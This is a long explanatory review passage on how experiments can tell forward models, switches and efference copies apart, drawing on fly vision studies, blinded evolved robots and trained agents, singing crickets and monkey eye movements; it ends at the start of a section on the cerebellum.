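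A plain switch can easily meet the first criterion. It can also meet part of the second, because feedback often arrives late and outlasts the command, so even a switch needs some allowance for delay. Without that allowance, a robot cricket with late inhibition turned back a little when its reflex came back on, because the visual signal had kept building up while the reflex was off. In Webb's example of a real cricket, a singing male inhibits its hearing in step with each burst of its own sound, but the inhibition apparently does not vary with the size of the wing movement. Good timing alone is therefore weak evidence for a forward model. A match in size across movements of different strengths is better evidence, and so is adaptation, although a boosted command could in principle show both.

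### Changing the feedback

One way to test for a match in size is to change how a movement affects the agent's senses. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt did this crudely by turning a fly's head upside down. Heisenberg and Wolf (1988), in *Reafferent control of optomotor yaw torque in Drosophila melanogaster*, glued fruit flies in place, measured the twisting force each fly produced as it tried to turn, and used that measurement to rotate the surrounding scene. This let them change the strength or direction of the feedback at any moment.

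In one experiment, Heisenberg and Wolf recorded the motion of the scene while a fly controlled it and later replayed the same motion to the same fly. During replay, the fly's responses to an added rotation were 50 per cent smaller for one of the two patterns tested and 65 per cent smaller for the other. So the fly's response to visual motion depends on whether the fly is causing some of that motion. Simple subtraction does not explain the difference, because the effects of the fly's own random turns should average out over many replays. Heisenberg and Wolf concluded that self-caused motion makes the fly more responsive to motion from outside.

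The experimenters also reversed the feedback without warning, so that turning right made the scene move right instead of left. In most cases, the first 0.1-degree step in the wrong direction set off a runaway turn, which would not have happened if the fly's reflex had been switched off. But the flies were making small wobbles at the time, so the result provides little evidence about what happens to the reflex during a large deliberate turn.

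Changing the strength of the feedback had much less effect, and the flies' fast wobbles stayed about the same over a 22-fold range. A fly that subtracted a prediction of fixed size should have had a large mismatch whenever the strength changed. Heisenberg and Wolf concluded that the reflex ignores motion in the expected direction and responds to motion in the opposite direction. That mechanism is closer to Webb and Reeve's directional inhibition than to a forward model that predicts how much the scene will move.

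Webb and Reeve had favoured inhibition as the most plausible explanation, but crickets did not behave as they expected. In a later set of slides, *Do bees have Bayesian brains?*, Webb presents data from Mark Payne in which crickets turned towards a sound with normal, inverted or no visual feedback. The crickets reacted to the altered feedback during the turn, which rules out a simple switch. Webb suggests only that an efference copy and a forward model are "possibly" involved. That caution is right, because a boosted command would also leave the turn sensitive to visual feedback.

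### Flies that seem to use a switch

In *A visual efference copy-based navigation algorithm in Drosophila for complex visual environments* (2024), Canelo, Kim and colleagues tested whether fruit flies use a scaled prediction or an on-off switch. They tethered each fly to a pin in a magnetic field, so it could rotate but not fly away, and moved a vertical bar to make it turn. They showed either sparse or dense dots behind the bar. When only the dots rotated, the dense pattern produced a stronger reflex.

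In simulations by Canelo and colleagues, a scaled prediction tuned to sparse dots was too small when the background suddenly became dense, and the simulated fly turned more slowly until it had relearned the size of the feedback. When the simulated fly switched the reflex off instead, it turned the same way on every background. Real flies turned by about the same amount whether the new background was sparse or dense, and their turns did not change significantly over roughly 14 more minutes with it. Canelo and colleagues concluded that flies switch the reflex off completely during these turns.

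Two of the three reviews that *eLife* published alongside *A visual efference copy-based navigation algorithm* bear directly on this conclusion. One reviewer argued that a prediction should depend on how fast the fly turns and need not depend on how many dots are in the background. The worked example supports this objection. If denser dots double the visual signal before the network subtracts the prediction, the turning rate drops from 10 to 5.6. If they instead double the gain of the reflex after the subtraction, the rate is $(10 + 8 \times 10)/9$, which is still 10. With an accurate forward model of turning speed, behaviour would then stay the same when the dots became denser. The reviewer proposed moving the background at different speeds, with and against the turn, as soon as the bar starts to move.

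Trischler, Kern and Egelhaaf (2010), in *Chasing behaviour and optomotor following in free-flying male blowflies*, had already run a similar test in another species. They moved the background with or against a small target that male blowflies were chasing. If the reflex had still been active, it should have turned the flies with the background. In the worked example, a background drifting at 5 in the direction of the turn raises the rate of the agent with the forward model to 14, while the agent with the switch stays at 10. The moving background had little effect on the blowflies' chasing, so the reflex does seem to be largely suppressed during a chase.

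Another reviewer of the fruit-fly study objected that the suppression might not come from a motor command. The moving bar could suppress the reflex through the visual system, or by drawing the fly's attention. This is plausible. Fischer and Schnell (2022), in *Multiple mechanisms mediate the suppression of motion vision during escape maneuvers*, recorded from cells in the fly's visual system that help to drive the optomotor reflex. They found that looming objects could themselves alter how these cells processed background motion. A useful control would compare trials in which the fly turns towards the bar with trials in which it sees the same bar but stays still. If the reflex is weak in both, no copy of the command is needed to explain the suppression.

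Recordings also suggest that the same animal uses different mechanisms for different turns. Kim, Fenk and colleagues (2016), in *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system*, recorded from nine visual cells involved in the reflex and found that the size of the motor-related input differed from cell to cell. Canelo and colleagues describe these inputs as matched to the visual motion expected for each cell type, and as reversing with the direction of the turn. This pattern looks much more like a scaled prediction than a switch. During the escape turns that Fischer and Schnell studied, however, the input suppressed responses to motion whichever way the fly turned, and only in some of the cells. So evidence of a switch in one behaviour is not evidence against a forward model in another, even when both use the same reflex.

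### Partial cuts, relearning and rescue

Weakening a coupling by degrees gives more information than removing it. In the worked example, a forward model with a fraction $a$ of its prediction remaining gives a turning rate of $2 + 8a$, so half the signal gives 6. With an on-off switch, the rate should stay at 10 until the signal becomes too weak to operate the switch, then drop to 2. With a switch that weakens the reflex in proportion to its signal, half the signal gives 3.3. Strengthening the coupling is just as useful. At one and a half times the normal strength, a forward model would make the agent turn too fast, at 14, while a switch that already turns the reflex fully off would leave the rate at 10. These figures assume that halving the connections halves the signal they deliver. Neurons with thresholds can turn a smooth change in a prediction into a sudden change in behaviour, so the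 experimenter should also measure the delivered signal.

Relearning tests the third of Webb's criteria. Suppose a change to the agent's body or camera doubles the visual motion that each turn produces. The agent with the forward model slows to a turning rate of 5.6. Further training should raise its prediction from 10 to 20 and restore its turning rate to 10. If the experimenter then removes the change, the prediction is too large and the agent turns at 18. This after-effect is good evidence that the agent learned something about the size of the feedback. The agent with the switch should not show it, since the change never slowed that agent down.

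The agent could also recover by weakening its reflex, which would not involve prediction. The experimenter can check for this by rotating the agent while it commands no turn, since a weakened reflex would respond less than before. The experimenter can also cut the coupling after relearning, which should abolish the after-effect if the coupling holds what the agent learned. These tests don't rule out a boosted command, because a boost that grew from 50 to 90 would restore the same turn and leave the same after-effect.

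The most demanding test is rescue, in which the experimenter cuts the coupling and replaces its signal with the output of a predictor whose workings are known. For a simple robot, the predictor could be an equation that converts each commanded turn into the expected motion of the image. If the original failure came from a missing prediction, the behaviour should recover. Rescue also helps test the second premise, since replacing the prediction alone should not repair any other damage the cut caused.

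Recovery is convincing only if the wrong signal fails to produce it. A replacement that always predicts a right turn of 10 will make right turns at that speed look normal, even though it doesn't depend on the command. But when the agent commands a left turn of 10, the same signal makes it turn right at 6. Reversing a correct prediction is another good control. An agent that subtracts the prediction should then turn at 6 in the wrong direction, whereas an agent with a switch that responds to any strong signal should still turn normally at 10.

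Rescue can even reveal a boosted command if the experimenter feeds the known prediction into the visual side of the reflex and records the whole turn. The rescued agent will reach the same final angle as before the cut. But if the original coupling boosted the command, the intact agent started each turn with a burst of speed and ended it by swinging back, and the rescued agent will do neither.

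## Cutting off the senses to see whether an agent predicts them

The reverse of a rescue experiment is to remove the sensory input and leave every internal connection intact. If the agent contains a forward model, the model's output may substitute for the missing input, and the agent may keep functioning for a while.

People can do something like this. Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005), in *Internal simulation of perception*, start from experiments by Lee and Thompson, whose subjects looked around a room and then put on blindfolds. They walked to marks on the floor, avoided obstacles and threw objects at targets almost as accurately as when they could see. Hesslow had proposed that the brain manages this by running its normal loop internally: a prepared movement evokes the sensation it would have caused, and that sensation prepares the next movement. In symbols, if $\pi$ is the rule that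 turns sensory input into a command and $f$ is the forward model, a blind agent runs on

$$u_t = \pi(\hat{x}_t), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = f(\hat{x}_t, u_t)$$

Nothing in this loop comes from the outside world, so each error in $f$ carries over into the next step.

### Accurate predictions that failed and inaccurate ones that worked

The same three researchers had first tried rewarding accurate prediction. In *Exploring Internal Simulation of Perception in Mobile Robots*, Jirenhed, Hesslow and Ziemke (2001) evolved networks that drove a simulated Khepera robot along corridors. In each generation they picked the 60 robots that drove best, and from those the 30 that best predicted the next readings of their eight proximity sensors. They then took the 20 best predictors from each of two environments and blinded them for 10 steps at a time, replacing each network's sensor input with its own predictions.

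The two robots described in detail seldom hit a wall, but mostly failed to start a turn when they should have. Their sensors reached only about 55 mm, roughly the width of the robot, so the front sensors were rarely active. A network that predicted no change at the front was therefore right on nearly every step, but missed the few changes that should have triggered a turn. This made average accuracy a poor guide to whether the predictions could control the robot.

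In their next attempt, Ziemke and colleagues had the robot drive around a square of four corridors. Its sensor could detect a rod beyond the end of each corridor, up to 30 cm away, but not the walls. They first trained a small network to turn the sensor readings into wheel speeds. A second network took the readings and the wheel speeds and produced a substitute for the next readings. They selected this second network only for how well the robot drove while blindfolded, not for accuracy.

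In the best example, the blindfolded robot completed a lap of more than 100 steps, including four well-timed turns, on almost the same path as when it could see. Ziemke and colleagues give no overall success rate, but they report that many blind runs eventually ended in a collision, even with the best networks. In one of these runs, the robot made its first turn too early and at the wrong angle. With the walls removed, it went on to trace a path that had the correct shape but was in the wrong place.

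None of the second networks produced readings that looked like the real ones. When the robot could see, it turned because the rod had left its view, and its readings stayed flat for several steps until the next rod appeared. Neither network had any memory, so accurately predicted flat readings would have produced the same output forever, trapping the blind robot in its turn. The substitute readings kept changing during the turn, which let them act as a step counter.

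### Two ways to keep circling

A robot that counts steps may be timing its turns without predicting anything. Gigliotta, Pezzulo and Nolfi make this criticism in the conference volume *From Animals to Animats 11* (2010) and describe an experiment meant to distinguish timing from prediction.

Their agent was a simulated eye with a single light-sensitive point, which moved over a 500-by-500-pixel image. Blue varied steadily along one axis and red along the other, so the two colour readings gave the eye's position. The eye could move up to 5 pixels along each axis per step, and it had to circle the centre at a distance of about 130 pixels. An exact forward model for this task only has to add the commanded movement to the current position.

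The network had two sensory neurons, eight internal neurons that retained some of their previous activity, and two motor neurons. Two extra neurons replaced the colour readings whenever the eye was blind. Each trial lasted up to 4,000 steps. The eye could see for the first 2,000 and was blind for an average of 16 per cent of the rest, with longer blind phases in later trials. The agents were scored on moving around the circle at the right distance, and nothing rewarded the extra neurons for matching the readings they replaced.

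Gigliotta, Pezzulo and Nolfi ran the evolution 40 times, for 1,600 generations each. In 17 runs, the best agent kept circling when blind. Thirteen of these 17 agents switched to a different strategy when blinded. The other four responded to self-generated input much as they did to real input, and the researchers credit only these four with an internal model. When they blinded one of the four for 1,000 steps, it stayed on a roughly circular path that drifted slowly, and it recovered quickly once it could see again.

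The extra neurons' values differed in size from the real readings and varied more regularly. But they rose and fell with the readings that came one step later, which the researchers take as a sign of anticipation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rhythm generator that real input had kept in time would show the same one-step lead if it ran less than 1 per cent of a cycle ahead. A circle with a radius of 130 pixels is about 817 pixels around, and the eye can cover at most about 7 pixels per step, so a lap takes at least 115 steps and one step is less than 1 per cent of it.

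Almost all of the 13 agents that switched strategy had also anticipated their colour readings while they could see. Recordings from sighted agents alone would therefore have suggested that nearly all 17 had the same internal model.

Neither the robots nor the eyes needed to reproduce the missing sensations, because only the rest of the network receives the substitute. To keep the behaviour the same, the substitute has to satisfy

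$$\pi(\hat{x}_t) = \pi(x_t)$$

which is a much weaker condition than $\hat{x}_t = x_t$. If a motor neuron commands a right turn whenever a reading exceeds 0.5, a substitute of 0.9 works as well as the true value of 0.6. In a later paper, Gigliotta, Pezzulo and Nolfi (2011), in *Evolution of a predictive internal model in an embodied and situated agent*, again found that their agents anticipated functional properties of the next sensory state rather than its exact values. They suggest that self-generated states may hold more abstract information, tied more closely to movement. An experimenter who looked inside a network only for copies of its future input could easily overlook a working substitute.

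### How little a predictor has to get right

Long blind phases are a harsh test, and an agent can also learn from many short ones. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, introduced a training method of this kind, which they call observational dropout. The agent has two networks: a policy, which chooses actions, and a world model, which computes a new observation from the previous observation and the action. At each step:

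1. With probability $p$, the "peek probability", the policy receives the true observation, which also resets the world model.
2. Otherwise, the policy receives the world model's output. That output may itself be based on earlier outputs, so errors can build up until the next true observation.
3. The policy acts without any signal to show whether the observation was real.

Freeman and colleagues trained both networks together, using only the reward from the real environment. On average, the agent goes $(1-p)/p$ steps between true observations, which is 9 steps when $p$ is 10 per cent and 19 when it is 5 per cent.

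In one task, the agent had to swing up a pole hinged to a moving cart and then balance it. It still managed this when it saw only 10 per cent of the frames, and at 5 per cent it succeeded about half the time. In a car-racing game that the agent saw as compressed images, it could still drive around the track with 70 per cent of the frames missing. The world model predicted small shifts of the car relative to the road and some of the coming bends. It also predicted a bend that did not exist, until a real frame corrected the prediction.

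A third task, in which the agent collected apples and avoided fires on a grid, shows how selective these models can be. One type of world model was designed to apply the same rules everywhere on the grid. A typical model of this type, trained with 75 per cent of frames visible, reliably predicted the next view only for moves down and to the right, which was enough for the agent to get around. A larger, more general type learned nothing that the researchers could interpret as prediction, yet its agents scored almost as well. Freeman and colleagues compare this larger model to the hidden memory of a recurrent network, which a policy can use even if it doesn't resemble an observation.

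For the easier task of balancing a pole that is already upright, a model can be almost arbitrarily wrong. Freeman and colleagues point out that a designer can invent the pole's dynamics at random and work out a controller for the imaginary pole, and that this controller will often balance the real one. A simplified example shows why this works, and why it stops working in the dark. Suppose the tilt $x$ grows by a fifth on each step unless the controller acts:

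$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t$$

A controller whose model has $a$ in place of 1.2 will command $u_t = -a\,x_t$, which would bring the tilt to zero if the model were correct. If the controller observes the tilt at every step, the tilt is actually multiplied by $1.2 - a$ each time, so it dies away for any $a$ between 0.2 and 2.2. The pole therefore stays up even with $a = 0.5$, a badly wrong model in which the pole rights itself.

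If the controller then goes blind for $n$ steps, its model predicts zero tilt, so it does nothing while the remaining tilt grows. By the next look, the tilt is $(1.2 - a) \times 1.2^{\,n}$ times its original size. The pole stays up with at most one blind step between looks when $a = 0.5$, and with up to 12 when $a = 1.1$. How long an agent can go without input therefore partly reflects how good its substitute for that input is, but only for the errors that matter to the task.

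Freeman and colleagues also tested the world models more directly by training a new policy entirely inside a world model and then trying it on the real pole. The new policy may issue commands that the old one never did, so it could not learn from a world model that ignored commands and played back a fixed sequence. Models trained with about 3 to 5 per cent of frames visible did best. Some policies trained inside them could swing up the real pole and balance it briefly, although in one of these models the pole came to rest at a slant. When the original agents had seen most frames, their world models never learned the pole's dynamics, because the agents did not need to predict them.

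### Coping with self-caused input without predicting it

These experiments favor agents that replace missing input. Most work on forward models instead concerns input that is present but contaminated by the agent's own movement. *Embodiment enables non-predictive ways of coping with self-caused sensory stimuli* (2022) describes agents that evolved to deal with this contamination by means other than prediction.

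The agent was a simulated two-wheeled robot that had to approach a light and stay near it. Each of its two light sensors received a mixture of real light $s$ and interference from the motor on the same side:

$$s' = (1-\lambda)\,s + \lambda\,\psi(m)$$

where $m$ is the motor's activity and $\lambda$ was 0.5. The researchers, at the University of Auckland, designed the task so that subtracting a prediction of $\psi(m)$ would solve it perfectly. The motor neurons also sent signals back into the network, so an efference copy was available. Evolution started from robots that could already find the light without interference.

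When interference occurred only above half power, the best robot kept its left motor between 32 and 42 per cent of full power in reverse. Its ancestor had typically run the same motor at about 82 per cent. The new robot was slower, but its left sensor stayed free of interference. In some runs it circled the light with its left sensor facing inwards, while the right motor interfered with the right sensor, which faced away.

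When the interference grew with the square of motor activity, slowing down could not remove it. The best robot in this version reversed towards the light until the light suddenly came into view of the right sensor. The right motor then surged, and its interference arrived together with the light and strengthened the signal. In a third version, the interference oscillated constantly, up to about ten times faster than the light signal changed. That robot's sensor neurons had evolved to stay fully active when there was light and to dip with each trough of the interference when there was none.

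The researchers also removed all the self-caused input from the robot that had evolved with squared interference. It then reached the light from only 2 of 12 starting positions. The robot failed because it had come to depend on the self-caused input as part of its control loop, not because it compared its sensations with a prediction. In an animal, the same failure could easily have been mistaken for evidence of such a comparison.

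This result shows that a forward model is not necessary for this kind of problem, even when it would be a perfect solution. It is weaker evidence about how often evolution would find one, because the network was small and starting from a working ancestor favoured small changes to existing behaviour. The robots' light sensors also always had input, so the robots had no use for a substitute. They could keep the sensor signal clean by slowing down, but this would not restore the signal if a sensor were switched off.

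### Disturbing an agent that cannot see

If an agent was using its input and keeps going without it, something inside the agent can replace that input for a time. In the same 2010 volume, Jones, Jin and colleagues evolved simulated swimmers to approach a target. When they removed the target, the swimmers still swam, and the researchers concluded that most had never developed a working sensory system. A good control is to remove the senses and also hold the substitute signal constant. If the behaviour doesn't then collapse, the agent isn't relying on the substitute either.

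Even if an agent relies on a substitute for its missing senses, that substitute may not predict anything. In *Action-Based Cognition*, Ponticorvo and Miglino (2005) evolved robots with no sensors that learned to orient in a closed arena, using either feedback from their own motor actions or an internal clock. *The blind breeding the blind*, by Todd, Wilson and colleagues, describes adaptive behaviour in simulated creatures with no direct contact with their environment. A rhythm generator or a stored sequence of movements can clearly achieve a lot.

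The equations for the blind loop show why watching an undisturbed agent cannot settle the matter. Substituting the first into the second gives

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = f(\hat{x}_t, \pi(\hat{x}_t)) = g(\hat{x}_t)$$

With the command gone, the remaining rule only turns each internal state into the next, and a rhythm generator also fits this description. Blinding the agent at unpredictable moments rules out a sequence that always starts from the same place, but not a rhythm that the senses keep in time until they are cut off. Drift doesn't distinguish a forward model from such a rhythm either, because small errors accumulate in both.

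To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change the command during the blind phase and let the altered command reach both the wheels and the suspected forward model. According to Gigliotta, Pezzulo and Nolfi, Ziemke's blind robots drove forward for about 30 steps and then turned for about 5. If the experimenter halves the commanded speed for 10 of the forward steps, the robot will be 5 steps short of the corner after 30 steps. A robot with a forward model should start its turn after 35 steps, while a robot that is only counting should turn after 30 and hit the wall.

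A push from outside can separate a forward model from a switch in a sighted agent, but it doesn't help here. If the experimenter holds the blind robot back by the same distance without changing its command, neither the command nor any sensor reflects the delay, so both robots should turn after 30 steps. The push is therefore a good control, because a robot that corrected for it would still be getting information from outside.

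The experimenter can easily deliver the altered command in Ziemke's robots, where the wheel speeds are an input to the second network. This is harder in the circling eyes, because Gigliotta, Pezzulo and Nolfi describe no connection from the motor neurons back to the rest of the network. Any copy of the command would have to come from the internal neurons that drive the motors, so the experimenter would have to alter those neurons' activity.

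Ziemke's robots would probably fail the test. The researchers selected them for driving fast, so their speed on the straights probably varied little, and counting steps would have worked as well as predicting distance. Random changes in the commanded speed during training would have made counting unreliable and given a forward model an advantage.

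## Interrupting copies of motor commands in crickets and monkeys

An experimenter can alter a robot's copy of a motor command by changing a number in memory, but interrupting the copy in an animal requires finding the neurons that carry it and silencing them without disturbing the movement. Researchers have come close to this in singing crickets and in monkeys that move their eyes in the dark.

### A cricket that sings in silence

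A male field cricket sings by rubbing its forewings together. Each closing of the wings makes a pulse of sound at about 100 decibels, which is loud enough to dull the cricket's own hearing. In *Corollary Discharge Inhibition of Ascending Auditory Neurons in the Stridulating Cricket* (2003), Poulet and Hedwig played resting crickets an imitation of the song, followed by quieter test sounds. One auditory neuron's response to the test sounds fell from 5.6 to 4.4 spikes per burst and took 100 to 200 milliseconds to recover.

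To see how a singing cricket copes, Poulet and Hedwig recorded from this neuron and a second one, both of which carry sound information to the brain. Some crickets sang normally. Others had only one wing, so they made the singing movements silently. In a third group, Poulet and Hedwig isolated the nerve centres from the body, and the nervous system produced the song's rhythm without any movement. In most recordings from this third group, each neuron still received weak inhibition in time with the song. No sensation could have come back from the wings, so the inhibition must have come from the motor command.

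Between the chirps of a silent song, sounds from a loudspeaker made the two neurons fire at about 340 and 350 spikes per second. During the chirps, the same sounds produced only about 100 spikes per second. The wings make sound as they close, and the first neuron's response to it peaks slightly later, as they open again. The inhibition was strongest at that moment.

### Silencing and driving a single neuron

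Poulet and Hedwig (2006), in *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge*, found that a single interneuron on each side of the body is responsible for this inhibition. It inhibits both the endings of the sensory neurons from the ear and the auditory neurons that receive their signals. According to the University of Cambridge's *Corollary Discharge Mechanisms during Singing*, the network that generates the song drives the interneuron, which connects directly to neurons of the auditory pathway.

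An experimenter can silence or drive a single cell by passing a small current through an electrode inserted into it. Schöneich and Hedwig (2014), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, did this to find out whether the interneuron also protects a second sense. Crickets have wind-sensitive hairs at the rear that trigger an escape when a predator stirs the air. A singing male's wings also stir the air, but this doesn't make him flee. Schöneich and Hedwig recorded from one of the large neurons that carry the wind signal and found that the song rhythm reduced its response to wind by 40 to 95 per cent, even in crickets with no wings.

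The auditory interneuron does not cause the inhibition of the wind-sensitive neuron. When Schöneich and Hedwig stopped the interneuron from firing, the inhibition kept the same size and timing. Making the interneuron fire more during the song had no effect, and neither did driving it at about 50 spikes per second after the cricket had stopped singing. Its signal would also arrive too late. The inhibition begins at the rear of the animal as the wings open, but the interneuron fires as they close, and its spikes take another 10 to 15 milliseconds to get there. Schöneich and Hedwig concluded that a second pathway, which they did not identify, carries another copy of the song command.

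A lesion is easy to misinterpret here because the cricket has at least two copies of the motor command. Cutting the nerve cord between the thorax and the abdomen could remove the second copy and leave most of the first, and silencing the interneuron would do the reverse.

### A well-timed volume control

The cricket's inhibition clearly targets the right input at the right time, but as Webb noted, its strength apparently does not vary with the size of the wing movement. If we write the inhibition as a forward model $f(x_t, u_t)$, its output depends on when the command $u_t$ occurs but not on how large it is. This counts against a forward model only to the extent that larger wing movements make louder sounds. The calling song is highly stereotyped, and if every pulse is about equally loud, a fixed prediction will be about right.

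The second auditory neuron provides better evidence. It responds best to high-pitched sounds, and the song's main pitch, 4.5 kilohertz, usually inhibits it. A signal that cancelled the song's expected effect would therefore have to excite this neuron, but the copied command inhibits it further. The command also suppresses the neuron's response to sounds at 12.5 kilohertz, far above the song's main pitch. The song's higher harmonics might excite the neuron somewhat, so this isn't decisive, but the inhibition looks much more like a general reduction in sensitivity than a subtraction of the song's expected effect.

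Wind also weakens the interneuron's signal. In one of Schöneich and Hedwig's recordings, puffs of air reduced its firing from 4.7 spikes per pulse of song to 2.1. Wind does not make the song quieter, so if the signal predicted the song's loudness, it should not have halved. Schöneich and Hedwig suggest that the cricket becomes more sensitive to sound when it detects a possible predator, which makes sense if the signal works as a volume control.

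Calling this interneuron a forward model would be an exaggeration. Its corollary discharge predicts when the cricket will hear itself but carries very little information about what it will hear. This timing signal is enough to protect the cricket's hearing, but it also dampens the response to outside sounds that arrive during a pulse of song. Whether crickets can tell their own song from other sounds is a separate question, which Poulet told Live Science was "difficult to say".

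### Two eye movements in the dark

A monkey's eyes jump from one point to another about twice a second. These jumps, called saccades, vary far more in size and direction than a cricket's wing strokes, so a copy of the command has to carry more information. The double-step task, introduced by Hallett and Lightstone in 1976, tests whether the copy carries this information.

In this task, two targets flash one after the other in a dark room, and both are gone before the eyes move. The monkey has to look at the place where the first target was, and then at the place where the second was. Suppose the first target is 10 degrees to the right of the starting point and the second is 10 degrees directly above the first. From the starting point, the monkey saw the second target up and to the right. If its second saccade simply aimed there, the eyes would move diagonally and land 10 degrees too far right.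 To move straight up, the monkey has to take the first saccade into account:

$$s_2 = r_2 - \hat{s}_1$$

where $r_2$ is the position of the second target as seen from the starting point, and $\hat{s}_1$ is the brain's internal record of the first saccade.

The record can't come from vision, since there is nothing left to see. *Brain Circuits for the Internal Monitoring of Movements* (Sommer and Wurtz, 2008) reviews good evidence that it doesn't come from stretch sensors in the eye muscles either. When experimenters moved a monkey's eyes by stimulating the neurons that control the eye muscles, the next saccade did not correct for the shift, although the stretch sensors were working. When they stimulated the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps launch saccades, the monkey corrected fully, even after the experimenters had cut the nerves from the sensors. The copy of the command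 therefore seems to branch off at or below the colliculus, but before the neurons that control the eye muscles.

### Silencing the relay

One candidate pathway leads away from the muscles, running from the superior colliculus to the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and then to the frontal eye field, an area of cortex involved in both vision and saccades. About three quarters of the relay neurons that Sommer and Wurtz identified in the thalamus increased their firing just before a saccade, and most responded more strongly to saccades within a particular range of sizes and directions.

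Sommer and Wurtz (2002), in *A pathway in primate brain for internal monitoring of movements*, temporarily silenced the relay by injecting muscimol, a drug that mimics an inhibitory transmitter in the brain. The colliculus and the frontal eye field remained intact. This avoids the weakness of Sperry's fish experiment, in which removing the tectum (the fish's version of the colliculus) also removed the visual input that drove the behaviour. The injection impaired sequences of two saccades but did not affect the speed or accuracy of single saccades to a visible target.

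The relay on each side of the brain mainly represents saccades towards the opposite side. After an injection on one side, the second saccade went wrong only when the first had gone towards the side opposite the injection. Sommer and Wurtz mixed trials in both directions at random, so a drowsy or confused monkey should have done badly on both. *What the brain stem tells the frontal cortex. II* (Sommer and Wurtz, 2004) reports that reaction times and overall performance did suffer in both directions, which makes the one-sided errors more useful as evidence.

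On average, the second saccades shifted by a surprisingly small 19 per cent of the distance expected if the record were completely lost. In the example above, the eyes would land about 2 degrees too far right instead of 10.

A second measure showed a much larger deficit. First saccades vary a little from trial to trial, falling short of the target or going past it. The second saccade normally compensated for 97 per cent of this variation, but only 39 per cent with the relay silenced, a loss of about 60 per cent. General clumsiness is a poor explanation for this loss, because it would scatter the second saccades without weakening their average dependence on the first. An on-off signal can't explain the normal compensation, because it carries no information about how far the eyes moved.

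### Receptive fields that move before the eyes do

The double-step task requires a record of a movement, but that record doesn't have to be a prediction. The brain could store the command and use it only after the eyes have landed. Sommer and Wurtz then looked for evidence of prediction by examining what neurons in the frontal eye field respond to.

Each of these neurons responds to light in one patch of the visual field, called its receptive field, which moves with the eyes. Suppose the eyes are about to jump 20 degrees to the right. Just before the jump, some neurons whose patch lies 5 degrees below the point of gaze start responding to light 5 degrees below and 20 degrees to the right of the current gaze, where their patch will be after the jump. To do this, a neuron needs to receive information about the coming saccade.

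In 2006, Sommer and Wurtz's *Influence of the thalamus on spatial visual processing in frontal cortex* reported such shifts in 43 of 71 visual neurons that had connections with the colliculus. The sensitivity jumped to the new location without passing through the points in between, as expected if the neurons receive a saccade's size and direction as a single instruction. The shift also ran parallel to the saccade. A neuron that merely became more sensitive around the saccade's target, as it might if the monkey were attending to the target, would shift towards the target instead, a pattern Tolias and colleagues had found in another visual area. In the 12 frontal neurons that Sommer and Wurtz tested for this pattern, a light near the target did not produce a stronger response than a light at the edge of the predicted patch.

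Sommer and Wurtz then kept recording from eight of these neurons while they silenced the thalamic relay. The response at the future location fell in all eight, by an average of 54 per cent (range 16 to 70). The response at the ordinary location did not change significantly, so the drug had not simply made the neurons less responsive to light. Shifts that accompanied saccades towards the injected side did not change significantly either.

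The injections also slowed the monkeys' reactions, which lengthened the gap between the test flash and the saccade. The longer gap alone might have weakened the response. To check this, Sommer and Wurtz compared only trials with similar gaps, and the loss was still 44 or 55 per cent, depending on how they matched the trials. They could not rule out that some of the blocked signal had entered the thalamus from somewhere other than the colliculus, although their earlier recordings suggest that most of it came from there.

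If there is a forward model here, it is probably not in the thalamus. The relay neurons' activity closely resembles the collicular command, and their burst begins about 72 milliseconds before the eyes move. The shifted responses begin on average about 24 milliseconds after the eyes start moving, although the flash that causes them ends before the movement. Sommer and Wurtz infer from this delay of nearly 100 milliseconds that a network of neurons, rather than one cell, produces the shift. They call the thalamic signal a corollary discharge, but it is closer to an efference copy, which some later circuit uses to compute where each patch will land. Silencing the relay removes that circuit's input without damaging the circuit itself.

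Sommer and Wurtz could not test whether the signal is sufficient as well as necessary, because electrical stimulation of the thalamus would probably have activated fibres running down from the cortex as well as those running up to it. Schöneich and Hedwig could stimulate their interneuron alone because they had an electrode inside it.

### Explaining the partial deficit

Sommer and Wurtz suggested two explanations for why the monkeys kept some of their ability. The drug may not have silenced the whole relay, or other pathways may carry copies of the same command. Their 2006 injections allow a rough check of the first explanation. The two smallest doses, 0.4 microlitres each, reduced the shifts by 49 and 61 per cent, and the largest, 3.6 microlitres, reduced them by 55 per cent. If the smaller doses had missed much of the relay, the larger ones should have reduced the shifts more. But there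 were only eight injections, and the position of the needle may matter more than the dose.

Some evidence supports other pathways. Damage to the parietal cortex, further back in the brain, causes similar errors in people performing the double-step task, and so does brief magnetic stimulation of the region. The parietal cortex could have its own supply of copied commands, or it could receive them through the frontal eye field. If they come through the frontal eye field, the parietal cortex would not explain what survived when the thalamus was silent.

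A third possibility is that the task depends less on the copy than it seems to. Sommer and Wurtz argue that only a copied command can supply the missing information, which is too strong. The monkey saw both targets before it moved, so it could subtract one remembered position from the other:

$$s_2 = r_2 - r_1$$

where $r_1$ is the position of the first target. This gives the right answer on average, provided that first saccades land on the target on average, and it needs no record of the movement at all. What it can't do is correct for a first saccade that happens to fall short. A monkey that partly relied on this method would show a small average error and a much larger loss of trial-by-trial compensation, which is the pattern that Sommer and Wurtz found. For example, if the drug removed 60 per cent of the copy and visual memory made good two thirds of the loss, the average error would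 be 20 per cent of the maximum, very close to the 19 per cent they measured. The 60 per cent loss is therefore probably the better estimate of how much the pathway contributes. It is also close to the 54 per cent loss in the shifting receptive fields, where remembering the targets would not obviously help.

More recent recordings from two monkeys show relay neurons firing before saccades to both sides, not just to the opposite side. The untouched half of the thalamus may therefore have carried a second copy of the commands for the saccades that the injection was meant to block. That would explain why so much compensation survived, but it makes it harder to explain why saccades towards the injected side were unaffected. Silencing both halves at once would help test where the surviving compensation comes from. It should largely disappear if it depends on the other half, and stay at around 39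 per cent if it comes from a route outside the thalamus.

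## Disrupting the cerebellum and structures like it

Silencing the monkey's thalamus stops the copy of a motor command from reaching the circuit that uses it, but does not show where that circuit is. For limb movements, the leading candidate is the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain.

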